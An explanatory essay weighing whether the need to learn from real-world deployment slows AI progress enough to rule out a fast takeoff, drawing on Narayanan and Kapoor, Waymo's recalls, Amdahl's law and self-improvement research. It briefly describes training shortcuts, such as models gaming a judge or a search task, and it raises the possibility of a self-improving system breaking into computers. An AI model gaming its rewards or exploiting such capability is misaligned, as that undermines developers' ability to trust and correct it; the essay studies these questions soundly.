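# Learning from deployment as a speed limit on AI progress

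## What the argument claims and how the feedback loop works

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* with him, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and the internet, with effects that may be very large but will take decades to arrive. As part of their case, they argue that an AI system can acquire many abilities only by acting in the real world and seeing what goes wrong, and that this holds back progress no matter how clever the designers are or how large their computers. They call this kind of constraint a speed limit.

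The claim matters mostly because it would rule out a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years. People usually imagine this happening through recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. Narayanan and Kapoor already reject fast takeoff in the April 2025 essay, and in one section they argue that the need to learn from deployment limits the speed of AI innovation. Deployment means using an AI system to do real tasks for real users.

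They also separate three things that can each be slow. AI methods are general techniques, such as the large language models behind chatbots. AI applications are products built with those methods for particular tasks, such as code editors or driverless taxis. Diffusion is the social process through which a technology spreads and organisations adapt to it. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* like the essay, list obstacles at each stage: researchers herd around popular ideas, capable models make undependable products, and workers, firms and lawmakers need time to adjust. On diffusion, he reports that about 40% of US adults were using generative AI in 2024, but only for 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

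These stages are easy to confuse. People may rarely use a tool at work, which means diffusion is slow, even while the tool itself is improving quickly. The argument about learning from deployment is mainly about applications, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their case for slow impact would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. The stages are connected because applications learn from use. Narayanan says AI has finished learning from the internet and now "needs to learn by doing". If he is right, slow adoption also slows the product's improvement.

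### The loop, step by step

The developer of a driverless car, for example, first lets it operate where mistakes are unlikely or do little harm, such as on a few sunny suburban streets with a safety driver at the wheel. The car encounters situations nobody planned for and handles some of them badly. Those failures provide real-world feedback, meaning information about success and failure that comes only from acting in the world. Engineers turn the failures into training data and new tests, and the software improves. Someone then has to let the improved car drive in harder conditions, such as at night, in rain, in a denser city or with nobody in the front seat. That may be the company's own safety staff, a regulator or a paying customer. Wider use leads to stranger failures, and the cycle repeats.

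The history of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, has this shape. It began in 2009 as a Google project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, by the chronology in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund.)

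Developers can find some failures in the laboratory, but they miss more than one might expect. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis from the health-software company Epic. It looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is how doctors treat sepsis, so the historical records partly contained the answer. Better auditing would probably have caught this mistake, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing to improve, but they argue that nobody can list all such mistakes in a complex system beforehand.

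The same cycle can run extremely fast. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned chess by self-play, meaning it improved by competing against copies of itself. It started from little more than the rules and within hours played better than any human. Its games provided the data to train a stronger player, which then played better games. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that self-driving cars went through a similar cycle. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which yielded better data and then better cars, but this process took over two decades.

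They attribute the difference to how much each round could grow. AlphaZero's blunders did no harm, the rules determined the exact result of every game, and its simulation (an artificial environment in which a system can practise cheaply and without real consequences) was the game itself. DeepMind could therefore make the next round as big as its computers allowed. A car company can't go from a thousand miles on public roads to a billion just because its software improved last month. Safety limits how much larger each round can be than the last, and driving simulators are at best a partial way around this.

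The comparison is imperfect, though, because self-driving cars also needed better sensors, maps and computer vision, much of which did not exist in 2009. Some of those two decades went on waiting for these advances, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how much.

### What slows each round

With cars, the consequences of errors are the obvious limit on the speed of progress. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in the same month as the essay, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pressed Narayanan on what he meant. She summed up his thesis as two delays: a developer must wait to collect real-world data, and people may not want to be guinea pigs while developers fix the system's bugs. Narayanan mostly agreed, and later distinguished data that is hard to collect from errors that have serious consequences. In his experience,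 AI tools that research a question and write a report were more useful than agents that shop on the web. A bad purchase loses the user money, whereas a bad paragraph wastes only a minute of the reader's time.

When errors have serious consequences, dependability matters more than peak performance. The capability-reliability gap is the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does dependably. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, finishes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Cotra doubted that closing the gap has to take a long time. She suspected that AI lacks one or two particular abilities, such as noticing and correcting its own errors, and that reliability might come quickly once it has them. Narayanan conceded that a long delay is "not logically required", but he thinks it is the most likely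 outcome. The gap is an observation about present systems, and it implies a speed limit only if developers must close it through use.

Waiting for outcomes also slows progress, even where errors are harmless. A drug trial has to run until it is clear whether the patients recover, and the effects of an economic policy may take years to show. Running a thousand trials at once produces more data but doesn't shorten the wait. Verifiable tasks, such as chess and much programming, mostly avoid this delay because a computer can check the results quickly and automatically. Open-ended tasks need judgement about what counts as success, and that judgement often comes late. A lawyer may not learn whether a line of argument was wise until the case ends. Developers can use an earlier signal, such as a blood test result instead of survival, but then the system learns to improve test results, which may not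 help patients survive.

Much of what an organisation knows is also tacit. Nobody has written down who really approves a purchase or which customer must never get the standard letter, so a model can't learn these things by reading. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the feedback loop will have to run again in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Cotra had taken Narayanan to mean that companies must write special code for edge cases, or rare situations. He replied that they won't always have to, because a system can learn edge cases, but that the learning "will often need to happen within real organizations doing real tasks". This correction makes the thesis harder to dismiss, since progress in machine learning could remove the need for hand-written rules without removing the need to learn in a workplace. Narayanan told Cotra he would count it against his view if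 systems showed strong transfer, using what they learned in one domain, such as games, in another, such as office work.

Privacy limits how widely lessons from deployment can be shared. If an AI assistant makes a mistake in a hospital, the hospital may not want to send the record to the AI company, and health regulations may forbid it. More deployments therefore don't always mean more shared lessons. Waymo faces less of this problem because it owns its cars and collects all their data. Driving is an imperfect model for office work because its errors do more harm and its lessons are easier to share.

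The last limit applies to knowledge that no human has yet. To learn which drug works or which policy reduces poverty, an AI system would probably need experiments on people or institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that societies will not let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly, and they also think societies should not.

Of the limits listed, only the wait for outcomes is a fact of nature. The rest depend on how much risk people accept and what they are willing to share. They are still speed limits in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because more computing power doesn't lift them. But a government or company could choose to lift some of them, and Cotra pointed out that people who use AI for illegitimate or harmful purposes won't wait for regulators or public acceptance. The argument is therefore stronger for a medical assistant than for a criminal's hacking tool.

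### A small model of the rounds

A few lines of arithmetic show why the growth of each round matters so much. The model is an illustration and not Narayanan and Kapoor's own. Suppose the first round of deployment allows E miles of driving, each later round multiplies the exposure by g, and the final round must reach D miles. After n further rounds the exposure is E × gⁿ, so the number of further rounds is

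log(D/E) / log(g), rounded up.

If the first round covers 10,000 miles, the final one covers 100 million, and each round takes 18 months, the number of rounds depends on how fast the mileage grows. Growing tenfold per round takes 4 more rounds, or 6 years, while growing threefold takes 9 more, or 13.5 years.

| Growth per round (g) | Further rounds | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 21 |
| 3 | 9 | 13.5 |
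| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 |

Computing speed does not appear in the formula, so faster computers help only if they change one of the numbers that do, for instance by shortening the engineering work within a round. The most obvious number to change is D, which depends on sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. Human learners need far less driving than any of these figures.

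But D also has a statistical part that better learning doesn't reduce. If a fleet drives N miles without a certain kind of accident, the developer can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the accident's rate is below about 3/N per mile. A hundred million miles without such an accident rule out rates above about one in 33 million miles. If the final round has to prove safety on the road, the developer has to drive those miles however good the software already is.

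A constant g is probably the least realistic part of the model. Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, or about twelvefold per 18 months. Its total driverless mileage grew more slowly after that, from 127 million miles through September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), to 271 million by June 2026, or roughly four and a half times per 18 months. Both rates come from a period when the cars already worked and cities had already let them in. Before that, Waymo took eleven years from its founding to launch its first public driverless service.

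### Waymo's road record in 2026

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. By its own analysis, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for average human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, and the reduction was 95% for crashes with serious injury or death. IIHS researchers examined about 50 million of those miles, driven up to 2024, and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. They found 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer injury crashes.

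Seventeen years after Waymo's project began, the feedback loop has produced a driver that does better than the average human on city streets. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about how long such abilities take to develop, not whether they are possible. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles to compare. It also does not report deaths separately, because even 271 million miles are too few for a statistically firm result.

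Waymo's latest expansion was onto freeways, where it began taking riders around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, and new failures followed. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, and on 18 May seven more drove between the cones into a work area in the San Francisco Bay Area (Neowin, *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*). In June Waymo reported the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, which put the number of potentially affected vehicles at 3,871 (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving and, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), began a software update on 16 June.

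Waymo's problem with closed lanes recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) counts this as the second freeway halt of the year in California. A new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November the only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

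These events are rare. Waymo (2026) gave its total through March as just over 220 million miles, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, it would have driven about 20 million miles between 1 October and 6 November, so eight incidents come to roughly one per 2.5 million miles of all driving, though the rate per freeway mile must have been higher. A test programme of 100,000 mixed miles would most likely have had no such incidents. This is good evidence that wide deployment reveals failures that small trials miss.

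The Waymo case is weaker evidence that experience was the bottleneck. Waymo knew about closed construction lanes by April, and it updated its software about two months after the first incident, far less than the 18-month round in the model above. Similar incidents recurred in the autumn, though it is unclear whether they had the same cause as the spring ones. If they did, Waymo lacked a lasting fix, and more miles might not have produced one sooner. A better learning method might have drawn the general lesson from the Phoenix cases alone, but the record is not enough to tell.

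School buses posed a similar problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles after numerous incidents in which cars passed stopped school buses, most of them after the company said it had deployed a fix. The second November recall came from a more unusual incident, in which a car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection, something temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. It's hard to imagine an engineer anticipating that sequence. Waymo finished the software update for it on 6 November, before filing the recall.

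California banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways over the closed-lane incidents, which Waymo says caused no collisions or injuries. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the ban lasts until the company shows the Department of Motor Vehicles that it has taken effective corrective action. In the model's terms, Waymo's driverless exposure on California freeways fell to zero because a regulator judged the risk to road workers too high, despite the company's strong crash record on city streets.

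## From slow learning to the case against a fast takeoff

A slow feedback loop for driverless cars doesn't by itself rule out a fast takeoff. One company might need twenty years to perfect a taxi while another sets off recursive self-improvement in its own laboratory. Ruling that out takes a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that beats people at almost all work needs abilities that it can learn only from real-world feedback.
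2. A laboratory can't make that feedback arrive much faster, because most of the delay comes from other people's tolerance for risk and from outcomes that take time.
3. Automating AI research speeds up only the work that happens inside the laboratory.
4. Automated AI research will therefore not produce broadly superhuman AI quickly.

This argument works only if AI needs a large amount of real-world feedback or has to wait a long time for it. If an AI could pick up everything it lacked in three weeks of office work, takeoff could still be fast. The conclusion also covers only *broadly* superhuman AI. It doesn't rule out a system that becomes dramatically better at programming and AI research within months but remains a poor hospital manager. Such a system could still do a lot of damage, for example by breaking into computers.

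### How Narayanan and Kapoor arrived at the argument

The essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025 contains most parts of this argument but doesn't combine them this way. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in it that real-world feedback limits AI applications, but they give different limits for AI methods. One is that researchers herd around popular ideas, which sidelined neural networks for decades. The number of machine-learning papers was doubling in under two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that new ideas were replacing old ones equally fast. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. The other limits they mention are hardware, the cost of computing and companies' growing reluctance to share results.

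These limits on methods have little to do with deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor think it more likely that AI's role in AI research will grow gradually, but they allow that self-improvement might bring "unbounded speedups in methods". They could accept that possibility because their case for slow impact doesn't depend on slow methods. But that case doesn't explain why a laboratory couldn't build a vastly more capable system before anyone outside used it. They made that stronger claim later, in reply to people who pressed them on it.

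One of these people was Cotra. In her conversation with Narayanan, she worried that companies would aim their AI mainly at AI and hardware research. They would earn enough to keep going but wouldn't bother to make, say, a great personal assistant, since that would be much easier after an explosion in capabilities. The outside world would then get little warning. Narayanan thought this unlikely "because I believe much of the learning has to happen through deployment". Here he treats deployment as necessary for building general AI, and no longer just for building good products. He agreed that some executives had openly described the strategy Cotra feared, but thought companies had ended up putting far more work into products than they had hoped.

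Commercial pressure is a weak safeguard, though, because a company with enough money and a good enough AI researcher of its own could ignore it. Narayanan's reply therefore depends on whether the learning requires deployment. Cotra asked what he would think if AI systems inside the companies were working at the level of team leads and making purchasing decisions, and he said this would substantially change his views.

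Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and writer, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project made two related objections in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence within a few years. They argue that slow diffusion hardly matters for takeoff because the first adopters that matter are the AI laboratories themselves, which face little regulation, are very good at using AI and already work with their newest models. They also point out that growth can be continuous and still very fast.

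Both points seem right. On adoption, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from OpenAI showing that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. But a laboratory that adopts AI on the first day still needs a source of information about the world. Alexander and his colleagues say that superintelligence could overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This assumes that the superintelligence already exists, and the two sides disagree about whether a laboratory can get that far without feedback from the world. Their separate claim that future AI may need far less data more directly challenges the argument that learning from deployment limits AI progress.

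Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 with a guide to their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that recursive self-improvement (RSI) won't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't overcome the external bottlenecks to "building and deploying powerful AI systems". The April essay had mostly placed the external limits on applications and their use, so the word "building" extends their argument. In a footnote they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely "if RSI is achieved". The concession is sensible, but it fits poorly with their statement that RSI is not a crux for them, because achieving RSI would change little if the external bottlenecks were sure to hold.

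Narayanan and Kapoor made their clearest statement in November 2025, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with three of the *AI 2027* authors and Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. The group defined strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything they do, only faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody will develop this in a laboratory, for example by scaling up language models. They say that building it will need a feedback loop with the real world, which will limit the pace. They expect a lack of real-world data, among other things, to hold back recursive self-improvement (RSI). They also say that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. The three *AI 2027* authors gave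 median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had become more interested in measuring RSI than in explaining why it wouldn't matter. Their *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), published in AI as Normal Technology, lists data from real-world experiments as one possible bottleneck, along with computing power and others that nobody has recognised yet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they take RSI seriously and want to test claims about it, partly to get early warning of its effects. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's impact. They now seem to treat the need for real-world feedback as one hypothesis among several about what might limit RSI, which is probably right given how little anyone has measured.

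The basic idea is older than this exchange. In a LessWrong debate about the post "The Curve of Capability", the post's author argued that self-improvement will always meet some outside bottleneck, if only because information ultimately comes from real-world feedback. A critic answered that an AI could far surpass humans before reaching that limit, since people don't observe as fast as physics allows or draw every conclusion their data support. This is still a good answer, because a real limit can be well above human level.

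### Amdahl's law and the share that stays slow

Suppose that some of the work towards strong AGI does have to happen at the world's pace. How much this slows the whole project depends on how large that part is. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the answer. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

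1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does half the work of a 100-day project a hundred times faster, that half takes half a day instead of 50 days. The other half still takes 50 days, so the whole project is only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90 of the 100 days by the same factor, the project takes 10.9 days and is about nine times as fast.

| Share of work made 100 times faster | Overall speed-up | Time for what used to take ten years |
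|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 5 years |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 13 months |
| 99% | 50 times | 10 weeks |

Narayanan and Kapoor invoke the law in their 2026 post to argue that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that AI can help with would speed up overall progress only a little. That is fair if about half the work stays slow. But if only 10% stays slow, a decade of progress would take 13 months, which most people would call a fast takeoff. The argument therefore depends on how much of the work stays slow, and there seems to be no estimate of how much of AI development consists of waiting for real-world results.

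The law also assumes a fixed list of tasks. With cheap AI labour, researchers could rearrange the work, for instance by running thousands of computer experiments to choose the few slow real-world trials worth running. But new bottlenecks keep appearing. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies did not realise how much energy infrastructure they would need until they were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres.

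*AI 2027* accepts this reasoning for the near term. The joint statement says that, before strong AGI, automating one part of AI research leaves another part as the bottleneck, so total progress accelerates but not dramatically. *AI 2027* expects the dramatic acceleration once AI can do all of the research.

### Can AI agents do the research?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how close AI is to that point with what they call shadow evaluations. They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so an AI agent couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that the data in a table have drifted away from the kind a model was built to handle. An agent running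 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and full web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering without trouble, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing set-ups. This surprised the team. Of the eleven coauthors who answered a question about it beforehand, nine had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses even resembled the researchers' own early ideas.

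But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. They never got an acceptance in about fifteen rounds of self-review, and responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When the team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failures appeared, although this agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

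Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample, that the graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and that some of the core team are known for doubting that RSI is imminent. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. And they don't know whether AI progress depends on open-ended research at all, since steady gains on measurable targets might be enough.

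The study provides evidence about research skill but almost none about real-world feedback. The agents could run every experiment they needed on a computer, and they failed because they lacked judgement, not because they had to wait for feedback from a hospital or a customer. Developers might even be able to train that judgement in a laboratory by using AI reviews as a training signal, since the AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But both papers were bad, so it isn't clear whether the AI reviewers can recognise good research or would reject any paper.

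### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

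METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of this acceleration.

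The estimate is somewhat uncertain. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Even so, this counts against the expectation that herding or hardware would keep AI methods advancing at their old pace. It is much weaker evidence about whether the need for real-world feedback limits progress, because well-specified tasks need that feedback least. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, similarly says it is unclear whether the findings extend to messier work, but also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

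We can't tell from a doubling how much further the acceleration can go. By Amdahl's law, overall speed would roughly double if AI made half of the work a hundred times faster, and it could then increase little more until AI helped with the other half. Overall speed would also double if AI made all of the work twice as fast, but in that case it could still increase much more.

### Narrow and broad self-improvement

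Cunningham and colleagues ask when acceleration would keep itself going. They call it self-sustaining if progress in AI capabilities keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. An elasticity measures the strength of each link, as the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. In simplified form, acceleration is self-sustaining when

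(return to research) × (research effort's response to AI capability) × (capability's response to better algorithms) > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. (Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a given level of ability takes less computing power to reach.) They use 6.5 for capability's response to better algorithms, based on data from the Epoch index. Research effort's response to AI capability must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

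The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when estimates of AI's benefit to engineers were not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). By this calculation, the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining even with the fourfold estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. This is compatible with METR's doubling, since progress can speed up while a company is still adding researchers and computers.

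The calculation is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency go as high as tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. They also think the gain per point has been rising.

They expect some of the acceleration to come in temporary spurts, much as in Amdahl's law. If AI improves one part of the training process and not another, the neglected part eventually accounts for most of the training cost. Some parts are also close to their limit. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

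The part of the paper most useful to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is its distinction between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which produce economic value. The self-improvement loop depends only on the narrow kind, so AI could accelerate in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the results, while improving much more slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept improving them, and a shortage of data could prevent that.

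Real-world feedback would enter the model through that shortage of data, but the paper doesn't estimate how severe the shortage is. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates even of what AI companies spend on data. They also describe how narrow progress could become broad. While optimizing for benchmark scores, a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after deployment. An AI would then need much less feedback from the world, though the feedback would arrive no faster.

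## Can simulation and self-play replace real experience?

If practice in the real world is slow, an AI company could train its systems in simulation or through self-play instead. This worked for AlphaZero because chess has known rules and clear results, and mistakes do no harm.

Few jobs have all three features that help simulation and self-play replace real experience: known rules, results that can be checked quickly, and errors that do no harm. In a negotiation, nobody knows what rules the other side's behaviour will follow, so a system that practises against copies of itself may get very good at a kind of negotiating that no human does. A business plan can't be checked quickly, so a person or another AI has to judge it, and the system learns to produce plans that the judge rates highly, whether or not they would work. In surgery, errors harm the patient.

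A simulation solves only the last of these problems. Errors made in it have no real-world consequences, but somebody must first supply the rules and the scoring, and may get them wrong.

### Mathematics and code

Mathematics has the features that made chess easy for AI. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer check every step, so an AI can attempt a theorem thousands of times and learn each time whether it succeeded.

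*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-play system that uses 3,323 math problems from school to undergraduate level. One copy of a language model writes easier problems related to the ones the system can't yet solve. Another copy attempts both the new problems and the unsolved ones, and the proof checker Lean verifies its proofs. The first copy is rewarded most for problems that the second solves only occasionally. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of the 3,323 problems than a related model with 671 billion. The comparison favors the small model, which made millions of attempts while the large one had four per problem. Still, practice with a proof checker seems to make up for a large difference in size.

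Earlier systems of this kind stopped improving because the problem-writing copy learned to write problems that were hard but taught nothing. When Bailey and colleagues left this uncorrected, over 80% of its problems ended up with convoluted "either this or that" conclusions. They fixed it by adding a third copy that scores each problem for relevance and clarity, and they refined that copy's instructions by checking the generated problems for flaws. The system therefore still needed some human judgment about which problems were worth posing, even though Lean could check the answers.

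Other researchers have tried to remove the human material altogether. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model invents its own programming puzzles and a Python interpreter checks the solutions. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way improved its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Its combined score for code and mathematics was 50.4, slightly above the 48.6 of the best comparable model that had practised on human-written problems. But before this training began, the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text.

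Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed that head start too. They began with two networks with random weights. One writes short computer programs, and the other learns to predict their output byte by byte. The first earns a reward for programs that extend what the second has recently been learning. Without ever training on natural data, the second network got steadily better at predicting text, images and speech. Its error followed the curve

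L = E + A × C^(−α),

where L is the prediction error, C is the computing power used, and E, A and α are constants fitted for each kind of data. (Some natural data did influence the choice of training settings.)

This is a proof of concept, and predicting bytes somewhat better is much easier than doing a job. Cowsik and colleagues also distinguish general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, from what they call contingent information, the facts particular to one dataset. Self-play can teach the general patterns, but it can't teach a company's tacit knowledge, because that knowledge is particular to the company.

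In mathematics, models can make a lot of progress with general patterns and a checker. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). The three that OpenAI withdrew contained a sign error, which a proof checker would catch. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with Lean versions (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

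These proofs needed no customer trials or regulatory approval, so the need to learn from deployment evidently doesn't hold back mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since they used AlphaZero as an example of a fast loop. But their argument then covers fewer abilities than one might have guessed in April 2025. The results are weaker evidence about training, because the companies may have used Lean mainly to verify finished proofs rather than as a source of rewards.

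### Practice versions of office work

For other kinds of work, AI companies use reinforcement-learning environments. A typical one is a copy of a workplace tool, such as a code repository or an online shop, with tasks and a program that scores the results. The AI tries each task many times, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain say these environments are central to how the leading labs train their models. They cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in the following year.

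The first difficulty is scoring, because the tests that come with software check only part of what people want from it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues note in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that project maintainers would reject many of the AI-written solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks. They also point out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is precise enough to train on. Scores on such tasks can therefore rise quickly while performance on work that can't be scored automatically improves much less.

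Experts are also scarce. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he describes building one that trains models to resist prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. The tasks have to come from people who are very good at such attacks, and few of them are available to hire. If a company tries to go faster, he says, "you'll just produce slop". McIntyre sells expert-made environments, so he has some stake in this view, but he also says the situation could change.

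AI could perhaps build the environments instead. But Transformer describes sceptics who think current models don't understand messy settings well enough to simulate them, and won't until they have data from those settings.

A practice world doesn't always have to resemble the real one. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) used simple rules, without experts or AI, to generate fictional worlds of invented people. Language models had to search articles about these people to answer questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" After about 55,000 questions, they were much better at searching for real facts. On FRAMES, a test whose questions can require up to 15 steps, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 16 to 35 out of 100.

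The training worked because the designers knew exactly what skill they wanted to teach, which was breaking a question into steps and looking up each one. But when they added rare details to some questions to narrow down the answer, the models learned to paste the whole question into the search box. That found the right article immediately, so those questions didn't teach the models to work in steps.

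A simulator contains only what its makers know to put in it. If nobody has written down who really approves a purchase, a copy of the purchasing software won't include that information. Designers could vary such facts from one simulated office to the next, so that the AI has to learn how to find them out. Kabra and colleagues' invented worlds have this effect, because the AI can't rely on facts it remembers from Wikipedia. But in an office, finding out often means asking a colleague, so the designer has to simulate the colleague too.

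Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, thinks this affects AI research itself, because much of the knowledge behind running giant computing clusters or making chips is in people's heads. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting the recordings and learning to use them would still take a long time. He expects such obstacles to lengthen a takeoff by several years. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought disagrees, partly because companies have so much money to spend on the problem, but neither has a measurement that would settle the question.

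### Driving in a simulator

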